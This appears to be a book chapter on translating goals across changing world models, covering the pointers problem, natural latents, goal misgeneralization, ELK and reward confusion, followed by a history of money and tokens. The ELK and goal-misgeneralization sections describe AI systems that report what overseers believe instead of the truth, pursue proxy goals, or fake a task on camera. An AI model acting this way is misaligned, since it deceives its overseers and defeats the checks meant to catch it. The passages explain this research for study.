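In an invented example, a robot's old model has two states, "cube on the desk" with utility 1 and "desk empty" with utility 0. Its new model adds a third, because the robot has learned that the desk might hold a photograph of the cube instead. The camera shows a cube with probability 0.9 if the desk has a cube or a photograph on it, and 0.1 if the desk is empty. The cube and the empty desk are easy to translate between the models, but it is less clear how to translate the photograph.

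We start with what the robot would see. De Blanc measures the mismatch between two sets of predictions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they agree and grows as they differ more. We give it in bits.

| Translation of "photograph" | Predicted chance that the camera shows a cube | Mismatch with the true 0.9 | New utility of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube on the desk | 0.9 | 0 bits | 1 |
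| Half each | 0.5 | 0.53 bits | 0.5 |
| Desk empty | 0.1 | 2.54 bits | 0 |

Next we compare the effects of the actions. Suppose the robot can only wait, which changes nothing in either model. If we translate the photograph as a cube, the two become indistinguishable, so the translation back has to give each a probability of a half. This loses one bit for each state, or two bits in total. Translating the photograph as an empty desk also loses two bits, for the same reason. Waiting therefore doesn't favour either translation, and the choice depends on the camera, which favours the cube. This gives the photograph a utility of 1, so a robot that has just learned about photographs will settle for one.

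The robot does better if it can also shake the desk. In the old model shaking changes nothing, but in the new one the photograph slides to the floor and leaves the desk empty. Translating the photograph as a cube now gives bad predictions, and the best compromise gives the photograph a utility of about 0.2. The robot would prefer the cube, but would still go to some trouble for a photograph if it couldn't get a cube. More actions would probably lower the figure further, but it depends only on how well each model can simulate the other, not on what the owner thinks of photographs.

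De Blanc's own test had a better result. His agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that the corridor has five. He searched for a translation ten times from random starting points. The best one matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

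He described the method as ad hoc. It requires a finite list of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. It also fails if the new model allows an observation that the old one ruled out, because every translation then has an infinite mismatch.

### Wanting something that only one model contains

The robot was at least translating its own goal. A machine that serves a person has to translate a goal from someone else's model, which it can't inspect. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the *pointers problem*. People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light reaching their eyes. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*. If Z stands for the latent variables in a person's model, she wants to maximise

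E_person[u(Z) | a]

where a is an action and the expectation uses her own beliefs. The machine has a better model with different variables Y. To act for her using what it knows, it needs a function f that gives the value of Z for each value of Y, so that it can maximise

E_machine[u(f(Y)) | a]

The pointers problem is to say what f is, and whether it exists. Suppose a man wants his grandmother's ghost to be at peace, and not just to feel that she is. The machine's model contains no ghosts. If the machine plans with his model, it will hold séances that accomplish nothing. If it plans with its own, part of his utility function is undefined. Presumably it should do what he would want if he came to believe that there are no ghosts, perhaps look after her grave. But that depends on how he would revise his wishes, and we can't learn that by comparing the two models.

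A machine doesn't avoid the difficulty by watching or questioning a person to learn what he values. If it shows him pictures of possible futures and asks him to rank them, he may rank a future containing a massacre above one without it because the massacre isn't in the pictures. The machine could then learn that he dislikes news of massacres rather than massacres themselves. If it describes its plans instead, he has to predict their effects with his own model of the world, and a medieval farmer asked to choose between two programmes of genetic engineering would have no idea what he was choosing. The machine also can't learn from his behaviour how much he values the happiness of people he can't affect, though he may value it a great deal.

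*The AI is the model*, an essay on how machines might learn human values, doubts that we should expect to extract u as a separate object. A man's desire to go to the gym makes sense only in a simplified description containing him, the gym and the act of going, not as a desire for a particular arrangement of atoms. In theory, a machine that understood him completely could convert this desire into a utility for every possible history of the world, but the result would be far too large to build. In practice, the planner would have to keep consulting the simplified description, and the whole system would embody the man's values. This resembles the objectualist's worry that no finite list of preferences captures a sailor's love for her sloop. A goal about one cube should be much easier to export, though it would still need an f.

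### When two models must share a concept

The translation might be easier if some concepts are hard to avoid. A toddler can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so she must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Trees, temperatures and diamonds may be patterns that any good learner, human or machine, would pick out. Researchers call such patterns *natural abstractions*.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when two learners can be sure of sharing a concept. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Each variable accounts for everything that the two parts have in common. Once you know its value, learning about X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable Λ can be calculated from Bob's, whichever one he uses. She has that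 guarantee exactly when Λ can also be calculated from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. You can estimate the temperature very accurately from either of two small, distant regions of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the positions of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about those in the other. Bob's variable has to contain all the information the regions share, including the temperature, so the temperature can be calculated from it even though Bob may never have heard of temperature.

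The second condition is also necessary, because Bob might choose an unhelpful variable. He could use X₁ itself, which trivially explains everything that X₁ shares with X₂. Then Alice's variable can be calculated from his only if X₁ alone determines it. He could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine Alice's variable too.

Real cases rarely meet the conditions exactly, but the theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell imagine Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the process. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's result.

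Being a diamond is plausibly close to a natural latent, because you can identify the material from either half of a stone, and the material explains much of what the halves have in common. If so, a chemist from 1900 and a modern physicist who predict the same things about the two halves should both have the concept in some form, and it has a good chance of surviving a change of ontology. Being the cube that a certain committee cast for a certain winner is different, because if somebody has made an exact copy, you can't tell from any part of the cube which one it is. The committee's minutes and the winner's diary might both identify the original, but you couldn't learn from either that someone secretly swapped the cubes last night.

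The theorem also requires the two learners to agree already on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and for many pairs of parts no natural latent exists. It guarantees that Alice's concept is present somewhere in Bob's model, but provides no way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions a first step.

They also cite evidence that concepts converge, including research suggesting that different neural networks largely develop the same internal representations. An earlier paper is less encouraging. *Asking without Telling* (2020) extracted categories from two language models, ELMo and BERT, without specifying in advance which categories to look for. ELMo clearly distinguished people as a category, while BERT distinguished dates. However, the method often misses categories that are there, so the models may have had more in common than it found.

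An older objection is that latent variables aren't in the world. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that investigators name such variables and then treat them as real. In his view, "verbal ability" is only shorthand for the correlations between certain test scores. This complaint mostly doesn't apply to natural latents, because anyone can calculate them from the observed parts. But for the same reason, a fact that the observed parts don't settle, such as a secret swap, can't be a natural latent over them.

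### Teaching a goal by example

We could show a machine examples of what we want instead of translating a definition into each new model. Abram Demski considers this in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, using a machine that has to learn to build bridges. If it learns to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images, it may play itself a video of a bridge instead of building one. Demski suggests that it first learn a model of the world, as Hibbard's agent does, and then learn which states of that model count as building a bridge. If the model changes, the machine can go back to the original examples and learn the category again in the new terms.

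Because people have to label the examples, "this is a recording that people labelled as a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as "this is a bridge" does. Suppose people label 1,000 recordings and get ten wrong. The intended category agrees with 990 of the labels, and the unintended one agrees with all 1,000. More examples can't rule out the unintended category, because it will fit their labels too. If the labels contain no mistakes, both categories fit equally well. The machine might then choose the intended one because it is simpler, but this isn't guaranteed.

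Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels anything. People would call it a bridge, but the unintended category would exclude it. This only works if the machine can describe its hypotheses and imaginary worlds in terms people understand, which is the translation problem again.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version 2022) shows trained systems going wrong through a simpler ambiguity of this sort in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The researchers trained small neural networks on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, giving a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

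When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since it was always for the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level.

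The agent might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so the researchers tested it on levels where it could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right each time. The system also had a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The two parts had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it doubtful that the system had a single goal to identify.

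In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A person who behaved like this would seem to have come to value keys for their own sake.

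Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could pursue a coin placed anywhere.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal in *CoinRun* without giving any rewards in the new levels. Their program, ACE, used images from 50 unrewarded levels with the coin in random places to produce two hypotheses about what the original reward had been for. One version pursued both possible goals at once. In the other, a person saw a picture illustrating each hypothesis and chose the coin. They then tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

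| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent got the coin only slightly more often than the agent in the first row, which ran into the coin by accident on its way, and the difference could come from dying less often. So getting the coin in more than half the levels is not good evidence that the ordinary agent was pursuing it. ACE did better using a single choice by a person, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The company that employed some of the researchers owns the method, which makes the result harder for others to check.

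Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that finds the revealing cases by itself. If the cheese is in the corner of a maze in 99 levels out of 100, a mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, and one that goes to the cheese scores 1. Training rarely finds the best behaviour, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce the mouse that goes to the corner. But suppose an adversary chooses the levels, looking for those with the highest *regret*, which is the gap between what the mouse scores and what it could have scored. The adversary will keep putting the cheese somewhere else, because there the mouse that goes to the corner scores 0 when it could have scored 1.

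Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret must score close to the best possible in any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, methods based on regret were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always prevent the problem. The proof assumes that the trainers can create the revealing levels and will give the correct reward in them. Giving the correct reward is easy in a maze, where anybody can see where the cheese is.

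### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes the trainers can't tell where the object is. In 2021 Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center published a report on the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which it considers central to alignment. In the report's example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras and traps, and a machine has learned to predict very accurately what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could put a screen in front of a camera and take the diamond. The machine's internal state probably contains the information that the diamond is gone, since it needs this to predict later images, but its output is a picture of a diamond on a pedestal.

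We therefore train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the machine's internal state and answer questions in English. We ask it whether the diamond is still there, and reward correct answers in cases where we know what happened. ARC's *ELK prize results* contrasts two things the reporter might learn to be. A *direct translator* reports what the machine's model implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. If the cameras are accurate, both answer yes when the diamond is there. If a thief has taken the diamond and covered the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there, the direct translator answers no, but the human simulator still answers yes.

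Training can't separate the intended rule from the unintended one if we know the right answer only when the cameras are accurate. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about chatbots. A chatbot that says what its graders believe scores as well as one that tells the truth when the graders are right, and better when they are wrong. As in Demski's example, the unintended rule never does worse on the labels.

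ARC invited people to propose solutions and looked for a counterexample to each. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or are harder to predict, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the images are the same, while a direct translator's answers vary with what is really happening. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. Suppose a person who saw the images would think there was a 1% chance that the diamond was gone. The reporter can use the machine's internal state to randomize its answers, and say that the diamond is gone in 1% of such cases. Its answers then vary without containing any information about the thief.

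Giving the human judges more time or the help of other AI systems improves their answers, but ARC doubted that this would be enough. A reporter could learn to simulate the better-informed judges, and a clever enough thief might fool them too. ARC thought that solving the problem would probably require examining how the reporter arrives at its answers.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* addresses the narrower task of distinguishing cases where the machine predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts the same picture because somebody will tamper with the cameras. ARC hopes to notice when a familiar prediction has an unusual cause inside the machine. If this worked, it would be enough to know that something was different from when the diamond was safe, without having to find the machine's concept of a diamond. But an unusual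 cause may be harmless, such as a new light bulb in the vault, so the method also has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't.

EleutherAI, a research organisation that later took up the problem, says in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that there is still no surefire way to find out what a trained system believes, and that researchers most often use some variation on asking it. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors state the problem in exact mathematical terms using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how an agent's choices, the facts and the rewards affect one another. In such a diagram of the vault, the diamond affects the reporter's reward only through what the judges come to believe. The diagram shows what a proposed solution would have to change, but it doesn't by itself give us an honest reporter.

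A reporter that simulates people can still be useful in easier cases. Suppose the owner has inspectors open the vault on randomly chosen days and uses their findings to train the reporter. It may learn to report what an inspector would find, which matches the truth as long as nobody can fool an inspector. If a thief can leave a fake that fools the inspectors, the reporter will identify it as a diamond. The owner will then need an inspector who can tell the difference.

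## What makes money and tokens work as things to want?

A banknote is a piece of printed paper that works as money only as long as people will accept it, whereas a diamond is still a diamond even if everybody forgets about it. Even so, people spend much of their lives earning such tokens, and chimpanzees have learned to work for poker chips. Some people go on wanting money when they no longer intend to buy anything with it.

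### What belongs to the token and what belongs to people

A token can stand in for many goods if it is countable, interchangeable with others of its kind, durable, hard to forge, limited in supply and accepted by other people. Such a token reduces the number of prices traders need to know. A barter market with n goods needs n(n − 1)/2 prices, one for each pair of goods, so 500 goods need 124,750 prices, compared with 500 prices in money. Szabo (2002), in *The Origins of Money*, puts the barter figure at n², or 250,000, which is too high because the price of apples in pecans also fixes the price of pecans in apples.

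Szabo thinks tokens had an earlier and more important use, replacing the memory of favours. Suppose a woman gathers blueberries for a hunter this month, and he can repay her only when the herds arrive in six months. Both have to remember the favour and agree on what it was worth, and she has to trust him. If he gives her a shell necklace now, she can give it back for meat later or give it to somebody else. Szabo calls objects used this way collectibles. He suspects they included some long stone blades from about 12,000 years ago, found in Washington state, that broke too easily to cut anything.

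According to Szabo, a good collectible is easy to keep safe, hard to forge, and easy to value by looking at it or measuring it. He explains the second property with the idea of *unforgeable costliness*. Suppose a necklace takes 40 hours to make and is useful only for exchange. If each exchange saves people two hours of bargaining and keeping track of favours, the necklace has made up for that time after 20 exchanges. The work matters because it stops people from making necklaces whenever they want something. Effort that a recipient can't verify, such as carrying a rock up and down a hill, wouldn't have the same effect.

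Wampum, the strings of clam-shell beads that Native Americans used as money, shows how much a token's properties depend on its surroundings. People could cut or join the strings to match a price. The Iroquois gathered the largest store of it although they lived far from the sea, and it was legal tender in New England from 1637 to 1661. Then European methods of harvesting and manufacture made the beads cheap to copy, although the old ones were as durable and countable as before.

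| Property | What it makes possible | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Countable | Paying an exact amount | Separate units, or a record that people keep |
| Interchangeable | Paying with any token of the right kind | Similar tokens, and people who ignore the remaining differences |
| Durable | Saving for later | The material, or somebody who maintains the record |
| Hard to forge | Accepting payment from strangers | The tools available to forgers and the skill of the people checking |
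| Limited in supply | Keeping its value | Natural scarcity, or restraint by whoever issues it |
| Accepted by others | Buying other things | Other people's behaviour |

Of the properties that make money and tokens work as things to want, only durability can belong almost entirely to the object. Even interchangeability depends partly on people's habit of treating one banknote as equal to another, since the notes have different serial numbers and a collector may want a particular one.

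Historians and anthropologists have challenged the common story that people invented money to escape barter. *What Is Money?* argues that most societies before the rise of states probably relied on credit and delayed favours, so there was no burdensome barter economy for money to replace. It also describes the *chartalist* view, which traces money to the taxes that early kings collected. The argument about credit is a weaker objection to Szabo, who also begins with delayed favours. But if people managed well enough with credit, they had less need for the collectibles he describes, and some of the necklaces may have been only jewellery.

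### How something comes to count as money

A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her suppliers to accept it, and they accept it because they expect the same of others. We can see how such expectations support themselves with an invented example. Suppose a seller has to give up goods worth 6 to her in return for a coin. If other people accept the coin, it will buy goods worth 10 to her, and if they refuse it, it is worthless. She should take it if the probability of acceptance, p, satisfies

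10p > 6

or p > 0.6. If all the sellers put p at 0.9, they will all take the coin and their confidence will turn out to be justified. If they all put it at 0.5, they will all refuse it, and they will have been right to worry. The coin is the same in both cases.

Economists disagree about what first leads people to accept money. Metallists think that money must be something people want anyway, such as gold, or a reliable promise of it. Prisoners of war who used cigarettes as money seem to support this view, although Lea and Webley (2006) point out in *Money as tool, money as drug* that such goods usually circulate at more than they are worth to consume. Chartalists answer that a government can give paper value by accepting it for taxes. In the example, if 70% of the people the seller might buy from need coins to pay their taxes, p can't fall below 0.7, and she should take the coin however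 pessimistic she is about the rest.

The philosopher John Searle described the general form of such arrangements as "X counts as Y in context C". Pieces of paper from a certain printing works (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C). He called the result an *institutional fact*, unlike a brute fact such as the paper's weight, which doesn't depend on human agreement. The rule usually applies to a kind of thing rather than to each item separately. A banknote that slips through a crack in the floor of the printing works is therefore money even though nobody has ever used it or thought about it. An undetected forgery can buy groceries for years without being money.

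Shoppers rarely need to distinguish wanting genuine money from wanting to buy groceries, but a forged note that shops accept separates the two goals. Someone who only wants groceries can buy them with the forged note, while someone who wants genuine money still doesn't have it. If shops stop accepting a genuine note, the person who wants genuine money has it for as long as the law counts the note as money, but the person who wants groceries can't buy them with it.

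Searle's formula fits bank balances less well, because no physical object counts as the money in an account. The philosopher Barry Smith raised this objection, and Searle later accepted that an institution can create something like a balance or a company without any object that has the status. A bank's computer stores a record of the money, but the customer doesn't get different money if the bank moves the record to another computer. So if an agent wants money, there may be no object to tie its utility to, only a claim that other people will honour.

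In *The Parasite* (1980), the French philosopher Michel Serres introduced the term "quasi-object" for a thing that gives people roles as it moves between them. His main example was the ball in a team game. A ball lying on the grass does very little, but during a match, whoever has it becomes the player to tackle or support, and everyone else takes up a position in relation to it. A player who refused to pass it would end the game. Money also gives people roles, such as buyer and debtor, as it changes hands. Serres's account is more a description than a testable theory, and the comparison is limited because a hoarder can spend his money whenever he likes, while a retired player can't do much with the match ball.

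### The stone on the sea floor

On the island of Yap, in the western Pacific, people have long used large limestone discs as money. They cut the stone in Palau, several hundred kilometres away, and brought it home by sea. The anthropologist William Henry Furness described the custom in *The Island of Stone Money* (1910). Because the largest discs are so heavy, a new owner often left one where it was, even outside the previous owner's house, as long as everybody knew who owned it.

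Furness heard of one family whose wealth rested on a stone that no living person had seen. Generations earlier, an ancestor was towing it home when a storm struck and the stone sank. The crew testified to its size and quality and said that the loss wasn't his fault. The islanders agreed that an accident at sea shouldn't affect its value, so the family could still count it as theirs, much as if it were leaning against their house.

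The family possessed the stone only in a very limited sense. Nobody in the family could touch it, or even find it, but they could spend it, because their neighbours would recognise a new owner. If the stone had broken up on the sea floor, or the crew had invented it, everybody would have gone on trading as long as they believed the story. A family member might have had reason to worry about the stone itself only if they wanted that particular stone to exist, rather than just wanting what it could pay for.

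Marking a stone could also change who controlled it. Furness writes that the German administration wanted the islanders to repair their paths, so it claimed some of the most valuable stones as a fine by painting black crosses on them. The islanders repaired the paths, and officials removed the crosses. The economist Milton Friedman compared this with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York setting aside gold in its own vault for the Bank of France in the early 1930s. The gold changed owners without leaving the building, and people in both America and Europe took the change seriously.

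Agreement didn't make all stones equal. In the later nineteenth century David O'Keefe, an Irish-American trader, supplied iron tools and carried stone from Palau on his ship in exchange for the islanders' coconut products. These stones could be very large, but they had a lower standing than older ones that people had cut with shell tools and brought back in canoes, sometimes dying in the process. This fits Szabo's idea of unforgeable costliness, except that a buyer couldn't tell from the stone alone how much labor and danger it had involved, and had to know its history. On a small island where people remembered where each important stone came from, this gave good protection against substitutes that were easier to make.

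People used the stones mainly for large or ceremonial payments, such as those connected with marriages and disputes, rather than for everyday shopping. The stones were durable and hard to forge, but they were not very interchangeable, because two of the same size could have different values.

### How a means becomes an end

In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued that money is so useful as a means that people come to treat it as an end. Unlike a hammer, which is good for a few jobs, money can be used to get almost anything on sale. *Georg Simmel's Philosophy of Money*, a 2014 post on the blog Waggish, explains his argument that the sum of what money could do is always greater than what we gain from any one purchase, because we give up all the other options when we buy. Money can then seem better than each of the things it buys.

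It can be sensible to prefer money to each of the things it could buy, even when the money has only instrumental value. Suppose someone has enough money for either an umbrella or a sun hat, and rain and sunshine are equally likely tomorrow. The right item will be worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, so buying either today has an expected value of 5. If she can wait until the morning and buy the right one, her money is worth 10, so she prefers it to either item.

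We can test whether money has become an end by removing its future uses. If it is raining in the morning, the shop is about to close for ever, and the money can't be spent anywhere else, our shopper should buy the umbrella. Someone who keeps the money anyway values having it. Simmel's miser gives up every use of his money in advance. Simmel compares his love for it to the love we might feel for an admired person whose mere existence makes us happy. Simmel adds that money can't disappoint the miser as a house or a holiday might, because it has no hidden qualities to discover after he gets it.

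An agent could also become a miser through a mistake in its accounts. Imagine a traveller who is about to cross a desert and has a coin that will buy a bottle of water from a machine. The water is worth 100 to her. The coin is also worth 100, since she can exchange it for the water. But if we write her utility function as

U = value of water + value of coins held

and put 100 in both places, buying the bottle gains 100 and loses 100. She has no reason to press the button, even though she will die without water. The mistake is to count the same 100 as both instrumental and final value. Like the penicillin for the sister with pneumonia, the coin belongs in her planning and not in her utility function.

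Lea and Webley ask why people want money so strongly when it has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for an instinct for money to have evolved. Their *Tool Theory* is that we want money only for what it buys. Their *Drug Theory* is that money also acts directly on motives that evolved for other things, as saccharin tastes sweet without providing nourishment. They suggest that these motives include an interest in trading and in playing with objects. "Drug" is a metaphor for anything that motivates us without providing the benefit the motive evolved for, whether or not it is addictive.

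The case for the Drug Theory rests on behaviour that seems odd if money is just a tool. After a decade of inflation, British people remembered coins from before the currency went decimal in 1971 as larger than identical coins with decimal names, which were by then worth much less. People also resist new forms of money that work well. In one brain-imaging experiment, the prospect of an immediate reward activated areas associated with immediate pleasures, although the reward was a voucher for an online bookshop whose books would take days to arrive.

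*Money illusion*, the tendency to think in amounts of money instead of what they will buy, is a more doubtful example. A 3% pay rise when prices rise by 5% leaves an employee about 2% worse off, as does a 2% pay cut when prices don't change. Many people would still be happier with the rise. But they may just find it hard to adjust for inflation, which wouldn't show that they value money for its own sake. When a currency collapses, most people quickly lose interest in it, as the Tool Theory predicts, though some keep the old notes.

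Lea and Webley accept that evidence against one theory is only limited support for the other, and that an ingenious person could stretch either metaphor to cover everything. Replying to critics, they still maintained that money is best seen as both a tool and a drug. Their second category is very broad, since it also includes Freud, Marx and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. For the miser, the most useful idea they mention may be the psychologist Gordon Allport's *functional autonomy*, in which a motive outlives its original reason. A man might save for forty years because he fears being poor in old age, then find at eighty, with far more than he needs, that he can't bear to see the balance fall.

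### Chimpanzees with chips and raccoons with coins

Experiments with animals show how a token becomes desirable without any laws, taxes or inherited ideas about wealth. In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe reported that he had taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave them grapes. They then learned to work a lever to get chips, and kept them until they could use the machine. They preferred chips that worked to brass ones that didn't. When different chips bought food and water, the animals tended to choose the kind that bought whichever they lacked.

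The choice between food and water chips fits with the animals wanting chips for what they buy. An animal that valued chips for themselves would have had less reason to change its preference when it became thirsty. Skinner thought that a token paired with many different rewards would keep its appeal whatever the animal lacked, and he explained money in this way. Wolfe's chips don't test that idea because each bought a particular reward. Their value also depended on a machine that Wolfe controlled, not on acceptance by other chimpanzees.

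Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and advertisements, had more trouble with coins. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described a raccoon that had to pick up coins and drop them in a metal box to earn food. With one coin, it rubbed the coin against the inside of the box and pulled it out before letting go. When it had to deposit two, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time, although it only delayed the food.

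The Brelands also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. At first the pigs did this eagerly, but over several weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig came to take about ten minutes to move four coins roughly six feet, too slow to earn enough food in a day. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

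An animal that used coins only to get food should have hurried when it was hungrier. The Brelands concluded that the coins had begun to trigger each species' natural way of handling food, which they called *instinctive drift*. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands described the raccoon's rubbing as "miserly," but the raccoon was treating the coin as food and probably didn't value being rich. Lea and Webley describe similar mistakes in the wild and the laboratory, such as male butterflies chasing cardboard discs as if the discs were females.

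### When a learning machine holds on to the means

Designers can cause a similar problem in a machine by rewarding a step toward the goal, even though the machine has no instinct to wash coins. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a small example to show that very little of this reward can be enough. The example has three states, which we can picture as waiting for a wage, carrying a coin, and eating the meal that the coin buys. The true rewards are 0 for waiting, −1 for carrying the coin, and a large value M for the meal. At each step of waiting, an agent that tries to earn the coin succeeds with a small probability ε. It can then keep the coin or exchange it for the meal, and after the meal it has to start waiting again.

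Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full round takes an average of 102 steps, 100 of them waiting, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, so an agent that keeps going round earns about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do. Suppose the designer also wants to encourage the agent to earn coins, and changes the reward for carrying one from −1 to M/20, or 5. A full round now earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but an agent that stands still with the coin earns 5 per step, so it will keep the coin forever. By the true reward it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

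If r̂ is the reward that the designer gives, keeping the coin wins when its reward is higher than that for waiting and

r̂(coin) > [r̂(waiting) + ε × r̂(meal)] / (1 + ε)

With these numbers, any reward above 0.99 for the coin is enough to cause the failure, even though the meal's reward is 100. If waits were shorter, the coin would need a higher reward. A reward of M/20 causes the failure only when ε is below 1/19.

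Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make a situation vulnerable. First, the agent can't often visit some states with a high reward, such as the meal. Second, it can often visit other states that lead to high rewards but are themselves much worse than average, such as the coin. If the agent could eat at every step, it wouldn't stop for a small reward attached to the coin.

They also define how far a reward function confuses ends with means. Let r be the true reward of a state and V its value, which includes what the agent can expect to follow if it acts as well as possible. The mistaken reward is, apart from its scale and starting point,

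r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. In our example, if we set the value of waiting at 0, the coin has a value of about 97 and the meal about 99. The coin's value is so high because the meal comes next. With β at 0.05, the coin gets a reward of about 3.9 and the agent keeps it. The failure begins when β is only about 0.02. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of confusion, however slight, the agent will get stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

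The confusion can come from the people who train the agent. In a common method of learning rewards, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the program treats their choices as depending only on the rewards in each clip. But a person may prefer a clip that ends with the agent holding a coin because she expects the agent to buy a meal with it. If people judge one-step clips this way, and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states, the program learns V instead of r. In the three-state example, the agent then keeps the coin whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.01 with our ε. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of r and V.

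Something similar happened in an earlier experiment by other researchers, in which an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function learned from people. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high as it climbed, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely without getting the key. In *Private Eye*, another agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues think this was partly a different fault, because the agent sometimes jumped and missed, apparently earning reward for nearly catching him.

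The theorem about slight confusion applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which won't be an exact mixture of r and V. So they have shown that a small mistake of this kind can be disastrous, but not how often it will be disastrous.

In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a safer way to reward progress. Roughly, the agent gains reward for getting closer to the goal and loses the same amount for moving away. If reaching the top rung earns 5, leaving it in the wrong direction loses 5, and the agent gains nothing by waiting on the ladder. This works if the designers know which part of the reward is for progress, but a reward function learned from people's choices doesn't come with that part marked.

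### Could money measure everything we value?

If we could agree on the value of everything, it would be easier to tell a machine, or another person, what to pursue. The mathematician John Nash spent years on a proposal called *Ideal Money*, a currency whose value would stay stable over long periods. He suggested tying it to an index of the prices of internationally traded goods, and hoped that money could then serve as a standard of measurement somewhat like those in science. An admirer of Nash goes further, arguing that since everybody has to accept money, a perfectly stable currency would provide an objective measure of value and make many hard problems about what people want easy.

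Nash's proposed stable currency would make prices easier to compare over time, but that doesn't imply that prices measure everything that matters. Similarly, keeping a ruler the same length makes it easier to compare this year's measurements with last year's, but doesn't let us measure temperature with it.

People can agree on a price without agreeing on a value, and they usually trade because they value the thing differently. If a book is worth $8 to its owner and $12 to a buyer, both gain from a sale at $10. In a busy market, the price shows roughly what one more unit is worth to buyers who are only just willing to pay. This is why water is cheap, although we would give up every diamond before we gave up all our water. Prices also depend on what people can afford. A rich man may offer $500 for a medicine to cure his mild headache, while a poor woman who needs it to survive can offer only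 $50. If we measured value by those offers, treating his headache would be ten times as important as saving her life.

Many things people care about have no market, such as a wife's love for her husband. If he turns down $200 of overtime to spend an evening with her, we can reasonably infer that this one evening is worth at least $200 to him. Economists make similar inferences when they ask people what they would pay to protect a canyon. But the $200 reflects only what this man would give up, and another man in the same position may value the evening differently. Only trade could bring the two values together, and neither man can buy what the other has.

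Selling some of these things would also change them. If the man paid his wife to love him, he could buy at most affectionate behaviour, and he might start to doubt the affection she had shown him before. He cares whether she is kind for money, so we couldn't infer the value of unpaid kindness from the price of paid kindness.

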